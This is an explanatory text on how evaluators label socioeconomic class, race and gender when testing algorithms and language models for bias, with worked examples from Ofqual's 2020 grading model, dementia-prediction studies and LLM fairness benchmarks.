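Using neighbourhood to infer a person's income risks the *ecological fallacy*, which means drawing a conclusion about individuals from the average of their group. Suppose a fifth of a city's residents live in a deprived district, where 40% of people are poor, compared with 10% elsewhere. An evaluator who labels everyone by district will mislabel many people, because most residents of the deprived district are not poor and half of the city's poor people live outside it.

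What this does to the result depends on how the system discriminates. One lender might approve 50% of poor applicants and 70% of others, wherever they live. Another might ignore poverty and approve 50% of applicants from the deprived district and 70% from elsewhere. If the applicants resemble the city's residents, the disparities are:

| What the lender penalizes | Disparity between poor people and others | Disparity between districts |
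|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 20 points | 6 points |
| Address | 7 points | 20 points |

An area label is therefore the right choice for testing whether a lender penalizes certain postcodes, but it would hide most of the problem if the lender penalized poverty.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an area label in its best-known test of an algorithm. The government cancelled exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic, and schools submitted the grades they expected their students to get. A statistical model then adjusted those grades using each school's past results and its students' earlier attainment. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) sorts students into three equal groups by an index of income deprivation among children in their home area. The model reduced the share of entries at each level by this many percentage points:

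| Grade | Low-status third | High-status third |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| A or above | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| B or above | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| C or above | 10.4 | 8.3 |

According to Schools Week, an interim report showed that the adjustments reduced grades A* to C more for students from poorer areas, and Ofqual then clarified that A and A* grades had fallen more for students from richer areas.

Whether the model seems to have harmed poorer students also depends on the baseline. At C or above, the gap between the high and low groups was 6.4 points after the adjustment, compared with 4.3 points in the teachers' grades and 7.7 points in the 2019 exams. Ofqual also cites research that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more than others', in which case some of the larger reduction in those students' grades was a correction.

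After a public outcry, students received whichever was higher, the school's grade or the model's. For Ofqual, Lee, Stringer and Zanini compared the school, model and final grades with those from earlier years in *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), analysing free school meals separately from the area measure. They found no evidence that the model's grades or the final grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged students. This conclusion is more convincing than one based on area alone, because eligibility for free school meals depends on the student's own family.

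Neither measure covers every student. Lee and colleagues found that about 6,300 GCSE entries from students with low earlier attainment and no recorded status may have received disproportionately generous grades. Most of these students were at independent schools. *Annex Q* left out students without an area score. If most of those students were also privately educated, its "high-status" third is missing some of the most privileged students in England.

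Lee and colleagues also put free school meals and the area measure into the same statistical model, as Ofqual does in its later analyses. The estimate for free school meals then reflects differences between students from similar areas, and the estimate for area reflects differences between students with the same eligibility. This helps separate family poverty from neighbourhood, but neither estimate is the whole status gap, because a poor student in a poor area may be affected by both.

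### Labelling people by what they post

Online communities can mislead in the same way as neighbourhoods. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, by Elisa Bassignana and colleagues, tests whether models match the writing style of people of higher and lower status. The test required text labelled by status, but social media users rarely report their incomes.

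For the lower-status group, the researchers searched Reddit and YouTube for words such as "poverty" and "frugal", which led to forums such as r/povertyfinance. They tried to exclude onlookers by keeping only Reddit users who had posted or commented at least ten times across at least three of the chosen forums, and took at most one post per user. On YouTube, they looked for video blogs with first-person titles. For the upper-status group, they applied the same procedure to hobbies such as golf and sailing. In total, they collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 video transcripts.

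Researchers gave four models from 2025, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and asked them to continue it. They compared the continuations with what the person had written, using 94 measures of style such as word length and pronoun frequency. On Reddit, 31 of these measures differed significantly between the two groups of human writers.

The models reproduced some of the differences, such as the greater use of pronouns in the lower-status group, but overall changed their style only slightly. When the prompt also stated the writer's status, they tended to exaggerate the differences, and all four used even shorter words than the real lower-status writers and even longer words than the real upper-status ones. Two models, Mistral and Qwen, wrote more for upper-status writers, although the real ones wrote less. In a follow-up test, Google's Gemma matched the upper-status group better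 than the lower-status one when it had 80 words to work from.

Bassignana and colleagues checked their labels against earlier research on Twitter, which had linked higher income to harder-to-read text. Six of seven readability scores differed significantly in the expected direction, but the differences were tiny. On a scale that estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text, the lower-status posts averaged 7.04 and the upper-status posts 7.18. Such averages can't show whether any particular writer is in the right group. The researchers also acknowledge that they used proxies and left out people of middle status.

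A more serious problem is that the two groups are not opposite ends of one scale, because money worries define the lower group and hobbies define the upper one. A well-paid engineer who enjoys saving money could count as lower-status. The groups also write about different things. Bassignana and colleagues argue that their measures of style do not depend on topic, but one difference they found was in first-person pronouns, and somebody explaining her own debts has more reason to write "I" than somebody comparing golf clubs. The models may have imitated the upper group better partly because its posts were about hobbies. Comparing golfers of known high and low income would help settle this.

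### One model under three measures

The best evidence on whether these choices matter comes from studies that test the same model under several measures. Medical researchers have done this with the HOUSES index, which they developed because medical records rarely include patients' income. *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* explains how it works. The researchers match each patient's address to public property records and add up four standardized scores, written *z*:

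HOUSES = *z*(bedrooms) + *z*(bathrooms) + *z*(floor area) + *z*(building value)

Unlike an area index, HOUSES can give next-door neighbours different scores.

Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, trained four models to predict from five years of medical records whether a patient would develop dementia in the next year. They studied 3,041 people in Olmsted County, Minnesota, and defined low status in three ways:

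- the bottom quarter of the HOUSES index, which included 652 people
- an Area Deprivation Index of 8 to 10 on the state's ten-point ranking, which included 774
- an Area Deprivation Index in the most deprived quarter of the national ranking, which included only 129

Only 40% of the people with low status on HOUSES also had low status on the state ranking, and 12% did on the national ranking. The national ranking labelled so few people as low status that its figure could not have exceeded 20%. The state ranking is a fairer comparison because it labelled about as many people as HOUSES did, but the two measures still disagreed about 904 people, or 30% of the total.

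To measure errors, Liu and colleagues averaged two rates, the share of healthy patients whom a model wrongly flagged and the share of dementia cases it missed. The table shows how much higher this average was for low-status patients than for the rest:

| Model | HOUSES | State ranking | National ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 11% | 16% | 34% |
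| Support vector machine | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Naive Bayes | 18% | 7% | 35% |

On all three measures, the models appear to work less well for low-status patients, but which models are worst depends on the measure. A hospital choosing between random forest and naive Bayes on fairness alone would pick naive Bayes under the state ranking and random forest under the other two. The support vector machine had the smallest gap on all three measures, but it was nearly useless for everyone. Its average error for high-status patients on HOUSES was about 46%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

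Some of these differences are probably noise. Liu and colleagues report every gap in the table as statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals for the low- and high-status groups overlap in all twelve cases. They tested the models on 30% of the patients, so only about 39 people in the test would have had low status on the national ranking, and about ten of those would have had dementia.

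The study also included a larger group of 19,572 people from the same county, for whom the HOUSES index was not available. Naive Bayes made about 6% more errors for low-status patients under the national ranking and about 6% fewer under the state ranking. The intervals overlap here too, but the estimated difference changed direction even though both labels came from the same index. The labels differed only in the areas each neighbourhood was compared with and the cut-off for "low".

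Liu and colleagues suggest that HOUSES may be better than an area index for reducing bias because it describes the individual's own home. That seems plausible, but they had no data on the patients' income or education to check it against. Their results show that the labels differ, but not which is closest to the patients' real status.

Studies that use different measures of socioeconomic status are hard to compare. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* tested models that predict childhood obesity, using enrolment in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, as a proxy for low socioeconomic status. The models did slightly better on Medicaid patients than on patients overall, which contradicts an earlier study of asthma. The two studies differed in disease, models and measure of status, any of which could explain the conflict.

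A company that relies on one measure may also narrow the gap on that measure while widening it on another without noticing. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by adding artificial low-status patients to the training data until the two groups were the same size. When they used HOUSES to decide who was low-status, the random forest's gap on HOUSES fell from 8% to 2%, but its gap on the national ranking rose from 8% to 25%. The 25% figure is based on very few patients.

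## Signalling class to a language model

An evaluator who tests a model with invented people has to signal their class in the prompt with a *cue*, a piece of text such as "working-class", a hobby or a name. The test measures how the model responds to that text. To conclude anything about how the model treats a class, the evaluator needs separate evidence about what the text conveys.

Suppose a CV screener gives an applicant a lower score after the evaluator replaces "rowing" with "darts". If she concludes that it disadvantages working-class applicants, she assumes three things:

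1. The model associates darts with the working class.
2. The score fell because of this association, and not because rowing suggests more stamina.
3. Working-class applicants really do put darts, or something like it, on their CVs.

Each kind of cue makes some of these assumptions easier to defend and others harder:

| Cue | Example | What it conveys about class | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|---|
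| Class word | "a working-class person" | Whatever the model associates with the word | That the prompt is a test of bias |
| Status fact | A parent's job, a low family income | One position or resource, fairly precisely | Hardship overcome |
| Hobby | Polo, darts | Taste, and the upbringing it suggests | Fitness, teamwork, a liking for gambling |
| Name | A first name in a user's profile | Family background, rather weakly | Race, gender, age, religion |
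| Dialect | Non-standard grammar | Schooling and surroundings | Race, region, reading level |
| Earlier conversation | Questions about cheap flights | Money and interests | Topic, length, reading level |

A model can respond strongly to one class cue and hardly at all to another. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, models adapted far more to a writer's status when it was stated than when only the writing style signalled it, even when asked to match that style. Stating the status did not always make the imitation more accurate. Real lower-status writers used more words that appeared only once in a text than higher-status writers did, but Mistral and Qwen reversed this pattern. An evaluator who relied on writing style would have concluded that the models barely respond to status, even though they respond strongly when it is stated.

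### Class words

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the most direct cue, a class label. Its 40 questions ask a model to choose between two people of different classes, such as which of them should get a client-facing job on a first impression of their clothes. Some questions offer the chosen person an advantage, while others ask whom to blame or exclude. The four labels (lower/working, middle, upper-middle and upper) form six pairs, which gives 240 prompts. Thirteen models answered every prompt, and two researchers independently judged whether each of the 3,120 answers was biased.

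The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (1 of 240) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% (81 of 240) for Mistral Small. Questions about lifestyle drew biased answers 25.13% of the time, compared with 2.31% for education and 0.26% for criminality.

This test can detect whether a model will rank people by class when asked. It is a weak guide to what the model does when nobody mentions class, because the purpose of the questions is obvious and a refusal counts as unbiased. Anthropic's models, which had the lowest bias rates, refused more than 80% of the time, while Mistral's refused less than 20%. Morehouse and colleagues compare this kind of behaviour to people giving socially acceptable answers in surveys. They cite research suggesting that language models also avoid direct questions that could make them look biased, yet show bias when asked indirectly. A model that won't choose between an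 upper-class and a working-class applicant might still prefer an applicant who rows to one who plays darts.

Class words don't specify what class means, so the answers don't show whether a model responded to a job, an income, an upbringing or an identity. The bias rate also doesn't show which class a model favoured.

Kumar and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that bias is strongest between distant classes. The highest rate they report, 18.92%, was for the upper class against the adjacent upper-middle class. The rate for the upper class against the working class was only 10.58%. Perhaps models refuse less readily when neither person seems disadvantaged. Refusal rates for each pair would help to test that.

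### Facts on a college application

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, signalled class through facts that appear on American college applications instead of class words. They invented 30,000 applicants, gave each a household income, and used it to generate four signs of status: ZIP code, public or private high school, eligibility for an application fee waiver, and whether the applicant was a first-generation college student. They also generated grades, test scores and activities with realistic links to income. Scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, correlated with income at about 0.4.

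Four small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, then played admissions officers at 60 colleges and answered "admit" or "reject". Nghiem and colleagues estimated how each sign changed the odds of admission, holding academic performance and the other signs constant:

| Sign | Effect on the odds of admission |
|---|---|
| Eligible for a fee waiver | 1.86 to 5.87 times higher, if the prompt did not state the college's exact acceptance rate |
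| First-generation | Clearly higher |
| ZIP code one fifth higher in the income ranking | 3% to 8% higher |
| Public high school | Slightly lower |

The first two signs helped poorer applicants, while the other two slightly helped richer ones. An evaluator who signalled status only by ZIP code would have reported a modest bias against the poor, with the effect compounding to between 13% and 36% higher odds from the poorest fifth of ZIP codes to the richest. An evaluator who used only the fee waiver would have reported a strong bias in favour of the poor.

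The models also gave the signs different importance than the researchers did. Nghiem and colleagues combined the four signs into an index, weighting each by its correlation with income. ZIP code had the largest weight, about 0.35. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models cited ZIP code in only 5.1% of explanations, compared with 66.8% for first-generation status and 43.9% for the fee waiver. One plausible reason is that colleges treat these last two facts as signs of hardship. If the models were following this admissions convention, they might not favour the same applicants for a loan.

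In their explanations, the models usually treated a fee waiver or first-generation status as a point in an applicant's favour, and its absence as a point against. Both groups therefore had a cue, so the odds don't show how much the models rewarded one group and how much they penalized the other. An evaluator could measure the two effects separately by adding profiles that leave the line blank.

This design can detect conflicts between cues, which a test with one class word cannot. The researchers also know every applicant's true household income, which is usually not the case in audits of real people, so they can check how well each sign reflects it. But the four signs leave out wealth, parents' occupations, tastes and connections, and the profiles have no essays, in which real applicants might reveal their backgrounds.

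### Hobbies on a CV

Zhao and colleagues, whose hiring committees of AI agents reviewed altered CVs, signalled status through hobbies. They drew up lists for 12 countries and sorted the hobbies by class, following Bourdieu:

| Country | Higher-status hobbies | Lower-status hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Club squash, rowing | Watching TV, bingo |
| United Kingdom | Polo, skiing in the Alps | Darts, watching reality TV |
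| Nigeria | Membership of the Ikoyi Club, polo | Sports betting, ludo |

For the main test, they took 200 real CVs for each of two jobs and made 30 versions of each CV. The versions kept the same skills but varied the hobbies, along with names, universities, career gaps and other details. The table shows how much more often the committees hired applicants with higher-status hobbies than those with lower-status ones, in percentage points:

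| Model | HR manager | Java developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | −1.2 | +3.0 |

Gemini favoured the squash players, GPT favoured the bingo players, and which group Qwen favoured depended on the job. Each figure comes from comparing about 2,000 cases with about 2,000 others, so gaps of around a point could easily be due to chance, though the gaps of three points or more are less likely to be.

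Before the final vote, the agents could ask to check an applicant's background. GPT's committees did so about four percentage points more often for applicants with lower-status hobbies, even though they hired slightly more of them. An evaluator who looked only at hiring rates would have missed this extra scrutiny.

This kind of test suits the law firm's CV screener, but the two lists differ in more than class. Several of the lower-status hobbies involve gambling or watching television, and a recruiter might mark a rich applicant down for those too. Rivera and Tilcsik's experiment with law firms was a fairer comparison, because its lower-class applicants also played sports.

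Some agents treated polo or sailing as evidence of discipline, which they could have done without using class as a factor. Whether they used class matters little to the law firm, because applicants who could never afford polo lose out either way. It would matter to an evaluator who wanted to generalize from hobbies to other signs of class, such as an accent or a parent's job. The label would also miss any response to those signs, and it provides no information about applicants who list no hobbies.

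### Four ways of signalling race

None of these three evaluations compared several types of cue on the same set of questions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, did so for race and gender. Theirs is the test in which a user named Tyrone asks about weight loss. They signalled Black and White men and women to the models in four ways:

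- **Name.** A short note tells the model the user's first name. The names came from three published lists, with 50 per list for each combination of race and gender.
- **Dialect.** The user writes in African American Vernacular English, which GPT-5 nano produced from the standard version. This cue signals race only.
- **Earlier conversation.** The question follows a real exchange between a chatbot and an American from the group. The exchanges came from two datasets.
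- **Explicit statement.** A note says, for example, that the user is a Black male.

Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, on three tasks: saying whether to seek medical care, what salary to ask for, and whether someone had broken the law. They built 4,440 questions for the medical task and 5,000 for each of the others.

They compared cues in three steps:

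1. For each question, they averaged a model's answers under one cue, such as all the Black names.
2. They subtracted its average answer to the same question without a cue. The result is the shift that the cue causes.
3. They correlated the shifts from two cues across all the questions. A correlation of 1 means that the two cues affect the questions in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

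The correlation averaged about 0.66 when two prompts signalled the same race with different types of cue, and about 0.98 when one prompt signalled Black and the other White with the same type of cue. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race did.

The average of 0.66 covers large differences between cues:

| Cues compared, for the same race | Average correlation |
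|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

Names and explicit statements may agree fairly well partly because both reach the model in the same kind of note.

A correlation of 0.98 does not rule out a disparity. If a model advised every Black user to ask for exactly $5,000 less than a White user, the correlation would be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. Names and conversations mostly produced little or no gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced one. Some disparities changed direction depending on the cue. When asked identical legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users favourable answers more often than White users under some cues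 and less often under others.

Part of the agreement between cues may come from the method. For each question, the researchers averaged 100 answers per run for the Black names on a list, but had only one answer per run without a cue. If that one answer happened to be unusually low, every cue would appear to raise it, and the shifts would agree even if no cue had any effect. This would inflate the correlations between names, conversations and explicit statements, so it doesn't weaken the finding that these cues differ. The effect is less clear for dialect, because each question had only one dialect version, and random variation in its answers would lower the correlation.

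### Whether the model noticed

Equal answers for Black and White users can mean that a model treats them equally or that it never registered their race. Tonneau and colleagues tried to tell these apart by asking Llama to guess the user's race from each prompt:

| Cue | Share of Black users whom Llama identified as Black |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% |
| Dialect | 14.8% |
| Name | 4.8% to 11.5%, depending on the list |
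| Earlier conversation | 0.13% to 1.7%, depending on the dataset |

Without an explicit statement of race, Llama nearly always guessed White. A test that used only names could therefore find no racial gap in Llama's advice because the model rarely connected the names with race. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, since what a model guesses when asked may not match whatever influences its advice. They also ran this check on only one small model.

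The cues also changed the prompts' reading level, which Tonneau and colleagues measured in American school grades. Prompts without a cue averaged grade 6.1. Including an earlier conversation raised the average by about five grades, while dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade.

For Llama's medical advice, they then estimated the separate effects of three things on the chance of a "yes":

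| Change | Effect on the chance of a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Llama guesses that the user is Black, not White | +5.9 points |
| The cue is meant to signal a Black user, not a White one | +0.3 points |
| The text is one grade harder | −1.3 points |

A conversation that raised the reading level by five grades would lower the chance by about 6.5 points, roughly as much as a guess of "Black" raised it. Reading level may not be the cause, because a prompt with an earlier conversation is also longer and covers other topics. All three factors together explained less than 5% of the variation in the answers. Still, an evaluator who compared a dialect prompt with a conversation prompt could easily mistake a response to style for a response to race.

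### Names that signal race and class together

Another problem with names is that they can signal class as well as race, if richer and poorer parents tend to choose different ones. Tonneau and colleagues point to earlier work by sociologists on this problem, including Gaddis (2017) and Crabtree and colleagues' *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022).

Suppose a model ignores race but scores an applicant 10 points lower if the name suggests a poor family. If 70% of the Black names and 30% of the White names on an evaluator's list suggest one, Black names will lose 7 points on average and White names 3, so the evaluator will report a racial disparity of 4 points. Similarly, in a test of class, if most of the poor-sounding names are also Black, a model that responds only to race will appear to discriminate by class.

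She can separate race from class by using Black and White names that suggest rich families and Black and White names that suggest poor ones. In the invented case, comparing Black and White names that suggest equally poor families would show no gap, while comparing rich-sounding with poor-sounding names of the same race would show the full 10-point gap. To sort the names, she would need ratings of how people perceive them or records of the parents' circumstances.

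Tonneau and colleagues chose the names most strongly linked to each race and gender and did not match them on class, so their lists don't have this structure. The correlation of 0.99 between the three lists offers little reassurance, because all of them could carry the same class signal. Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99 with each other, which suggests that much of the shift came from giving the model any name at all.

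### What a test of class cues would need

Tonneau and colleagues did not test class, so an evaluator can't assume that class cues would produce the same correlations. Class cues might correlate less because class has more meanings. But models might recognize class more easily in ordinary conversations, because people often mention money, work and school.

Repeating the experiment for class would require several changes:

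- All the cues would have to signal the same meaning of class. For class origin, the evaluator could compare "grew up working-class", a father who drove a bus, and a set of hobbies. If one cue signalled upbringing and another current income, a low correlation might show only that they describe different things.
- The right answer to each question should not depend on class. Advice on what salary to ask for would probably qualify. Advice on which university to choose would not, because the cost matters more to some families.
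- The writing samples and earlier conversations should come from people whose class the evaluator knows. The two conversation datasets record education, but not family income or parents' occupations.
- Names and dialects would have to be balanced by race.
- A neutral note, such as one saying that the user has a blue bicycle, would show how much of the shift comes from adding any note.

She would also want many answers to each question without a cue, to avoid the problem of the single baseline answer.

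### When cues ought to differ

One might object that a model need not respond to different class cues in the same way, since users reveal their class in different ways and for different reasons. Someone who tells a chatbot that she is working-class may want it to take this into account. Another user mentions an overdraft because it bears on the question, and a third reveals his background only through his grammar. A model could reasonably answer them differently, in which case a low correlation between its responses to these cues would reflect the model's behaviour rather than a flaw in the test.

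Tonneau and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that different cues for race may not all measure the same response in a model. They recommend using cues that real users produce, and using several of them so that an evaluator can tell which responses are specific to one cue.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 real English conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own age, education and other characteristics. They added questions about salaries, health, law, politics and government benefits to the end of each conversation and recorded three models' answers.

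The differences between groups were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most different groups averaged $342, while recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. Education was among the characteristics that made the least difference. Another model, Kimi K2.6, predicted users' education from their conversations about as accurately as random guessing.

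Conversation topic predicted the advice much better than social group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or looking for a job. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,677 on average if the users belonged to the same social group and by $1,681 if they did not. For users who had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,483 and $1,508.

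Neplenbroek and colleagues treat topic as separate from social group, though they note that topic can act as a proxy for group. This separation is harder to maintain for class, because luxury holidays and tight budgets are signs of economic resources and an evaluator could reasonably count them as class cues. The datasets don't show whether the people who asked about budget travel were poorer. If they were, poorer users would get lower salary recommendations even though the model never inferred anyone's class.

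How much this harms poorer users as a group depends on how often they mention budgets. Suppose such a conversation lowers the recommended salary by $1,000, and that 30% of poorer users and 10% of richer users have had one. If nothing else differs, the average gap between the groups is

(0.30 − 0.10) × $1,000 = $200

An evaluator who adds a mention of a budget to a prompt will measure the $1,000 effect of that cue, while one who compares real users will measure the $200 gap between the two groups.

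The objection therefore allows an evaluator to rely on one cue if she limits her claim to that cue. Stronger claims need more evidence:

| Claim about the CV screener | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It scores CVs lower when they list darts instead of rowing | Matched CVs that differ only in the hobby |
| It scores applicants lower when they seem working-class | Evidence that the model links darts with class, and similar results from other cues |
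| It disadvantages working-class applicants | Information on how often real applicants of each class show these cues, or results for applicants whose class is known |

The first claim may be enough for the law firm, which could then remove hobbies from CVs before the software reads them. A company that wants to make the third claim about its chatbot needs data on its actual users. Even the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues used are an imperfect substitute, because paid participants produced them, often from set opening prompts, and the researchers later added the questions about salaries and health.

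## How race, gender and caste raise the same choices

An evaluator who compares races, genders or castes has to choose what the category means, where the labels come from and often which cue to use, just as she does for class. Some of these choices can be the same as for class. For example, perceived race suits an evaluation of a CV screener for the same reason that perceived class does.

The biggest difference is who gets to decide which category a person belongs to. British statisticians assign people a class based on their jobs but let them choose their own ethnic group.

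### Five things "race" can mean

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, borrow a list of the dimensions of race from the sociologist Wendy Roth. Each dimension suits the study of different outcomes, which is the argument from purpose again. Here are five meanings of race, with an AI evaluation that would need each:

| Meaning of race | Usual measure | Evaluation that needs it |
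|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | An open question | Whether a chatbot gives worse answers to users who mention their racial identity |
| Classification by observers | Judgements from people who see a face or a name | Whether a CV screener rejects applicants whose names sound Black |
| Ancestry | Family history or a genetic test | Whether a model that predicts disease from DNA works for people of West African descent |
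| Skin tone | A colour scale | Whether a camera detects dark faces as reliably as light ones |
| Official category | A form with fixed boxes | Whether an employer complies with New York's rule |

Hanna and colleagues leave ancestry out of their own list because many researchers object to describing genetic ancestry as race. An evaluator of the disease model should therefore report results by ancestry and avoid calling the groups races.

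These meanings can produce different disparities. Suppose a screener passes 50% of applicants whose names it associates with White people and 30% of those whose names it associates with Black people. If 60% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants have names of the second kind, the pass rates by self-identified race are:

- Black applicants: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%
- White applicants: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 50% = 48%

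The disparity is 20 points by perceived race and 10 points by self-identified race. The first figure measures how the screener responds to names, and the second measures how much worse Black applicants do as a group.

### Race as a fixed attribute

Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute with a handful of possible values. They object partly because those values are a product of politics. In the late nineteenth century, the US census used terms such as "quadroon" and "octoroon" for fractions of Black ancestry. Interviewers decided people's race until the 1960 census, which began asking people to state their own. The federal government set five standard groups in 1977, allowed people to choose more than one in 1997, and added a Middle Eastern or North African category in 2024.

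They also argue that race is relational, meaning it concerns how groups stand towards each other and how institutions treat them. Demographic parity gives the same result if the two groups swap places, so it doesn't reflect which group has suffered slavery or segregation. Bradley made a similar criticism of class models that only rank people.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how little scrutiny race labels can get. The journalists and the company both relied on labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people.

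One option is to replace the categories. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that systems that ignore race will reproduce racial inequality, but systems that use racial categories rely on classifications that are unequal by definition. They propose having an algorithm find race-like groups from patterns of segregation, much as latent class analysis found the seven classes of the Great British Class Survey. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would still sort one another by race and would interpret the new groups as races. This seems right, because a biased recruiter responds to the race she perceives, regardless of the applicant's assigned cluster.

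The practical reply to Hanna and colleagues is that discrimination law and monitoring need categories that stay the same across companies and years. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) are also wary of simple categories but acknowledge that they are easy to measure and act on. In their example, US state and local authorities often left race out of their COVID-19 data, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until collection improved.

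That is a good argument against giving up racial statistics, but Hanna and colleagues do not propose giving them up. It is a weaker argument for using only official categories. In the invented case above, an audit by self-reported category would detect only half of the screener's response to names. The reply also depends on official categories being more stable than they are. Anyone comparing American figures from before and after the 2024 change will have to work out which people changed category.

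The claim that race is relational is harder to use because it doesn't give an evaluator anything to calculate, but it can help her decide what else to examine. Hanna and colleagues cite a review of predictive policing in 13 American jurisdictions. In nine of them, the software had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That problem could be found without comparing predictions by race. An evaluator could similarly check whether a lender's training data came from years when it refused applicants from certain postcodes.

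### How researchers have labelled race

Early fairness researchers did not use the stable categories that the practical reply calls for. For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers that discussed race at a leading fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. Only 24 papers named specific categories, and they used 14 sets between them. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and White. None of the papers used the exact US census categories, although 27 of the 60 described race in terms of legal protection. One team had no data on race or similar attributes, so they substituted the first two-valued variable in their dataset.

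Of the 24 papers, nine gave a reason for their categories. Three explained how they had handled multiracial people. One labelled them "mixed", one put them under "other" and one left them out.

Abdu and colleagues accept that different problems can call for different categories. But without a stated reason, readers can't tell whether researchers chose their categories carefully or for convenience. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) still found little attention to justifying these choices. To make them more transparent, Mickel designed CIRCSheets, a form on which developers record how they chose their racial categories and assigned people to them. Someone evaluating fairness by social class could keep the same kind of record.

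Datasets can also disagree when their categories have the same names. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four face datasets that all used the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset to learn how its labellers assigned race, then showed all four classifiers the same faces. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black but only 0.62 for those labelled White.

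The differences were larger when Khan and Fu collected photographs of particular ethnic groups:

| Ethnic group | Agreement between the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode racial stereotypes, which Icelanders fit and Sardinians do not. They had only 27 to 49 photographs per group, and the classifiers may have disagreed about some groups because they had seen few similar faces in training. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In most cases, these classifiers agreed with one another slightly more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having less training data. But if a dataset has few faces of some kind, so do all of its thirds,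 so the test can't show whether the labellers followed different rules or saw different faces.

In either case, results for "White" faces from two datasets may describe different people, just as two companies could report on different "precariats".

Text cues for race can fail at an earlier stage. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that signal a group without naming it, and asked 110 annotators which group each trait suggested. They dropped race from their test because the annotators did not agree enough on any of its cues, such as blue eyes.

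### Guessing gender

Evaluators who cannot ask people their gender often have software guess it from a name or a face. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, defend a narrow use of these guesses while condemning all of them. They call any such guess a prediction, and reserve the word *imputation* for predictions that serve only to describe or audit a group. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

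1. A gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender.
2. Every gender prediction does this to some degree. Even a correct guess assumes that outsiders can read someone's gender from a name or a face, and many systems have no label for nonbinary people.
3. Some discrimination against women depends on the gender that others perceive. A recruiter who marks down a CV because it has a woman's name on it is responding to the name.
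4. An outsider can estimate perceived gender, because it consists of outsiders' impressions.
5. An evaluator can therefore get a valid measurement of how a system treats people perceived as women, even though the individual guesses are illegitimate.

Accuracy and legitimacy can clearly come apart. Dong and Wang imagine an oppressive state that correctly identifies the people it wants to persecute.

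They use two terms from the writer Julia Serano to mark the limits of the method. It can measure *traditional sexism*, which targets women and femininity. They consider it unsuitable for measuring *oppositional sexism*, which targets people who depart from gender norms, and think it contributes to that harm. They would allow the method only where evaluators could not get its benefits by other reasonable means. The evaluator should also define the label narrowly, for example as "perceived gender based on a CV", and report only group results.

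Dong and Wang cite two earlier studies in which measured disparities were closer to those from self-reported data when researchers kept a model's probabilities instead of rounding them. They did not run an experiment themselves. For example, if 60% of people called Alex are women, each Alex would count 0.6 towards the women's average and 0.4 towards the men's. LinkedIn uses probabilities for race in much the same way.

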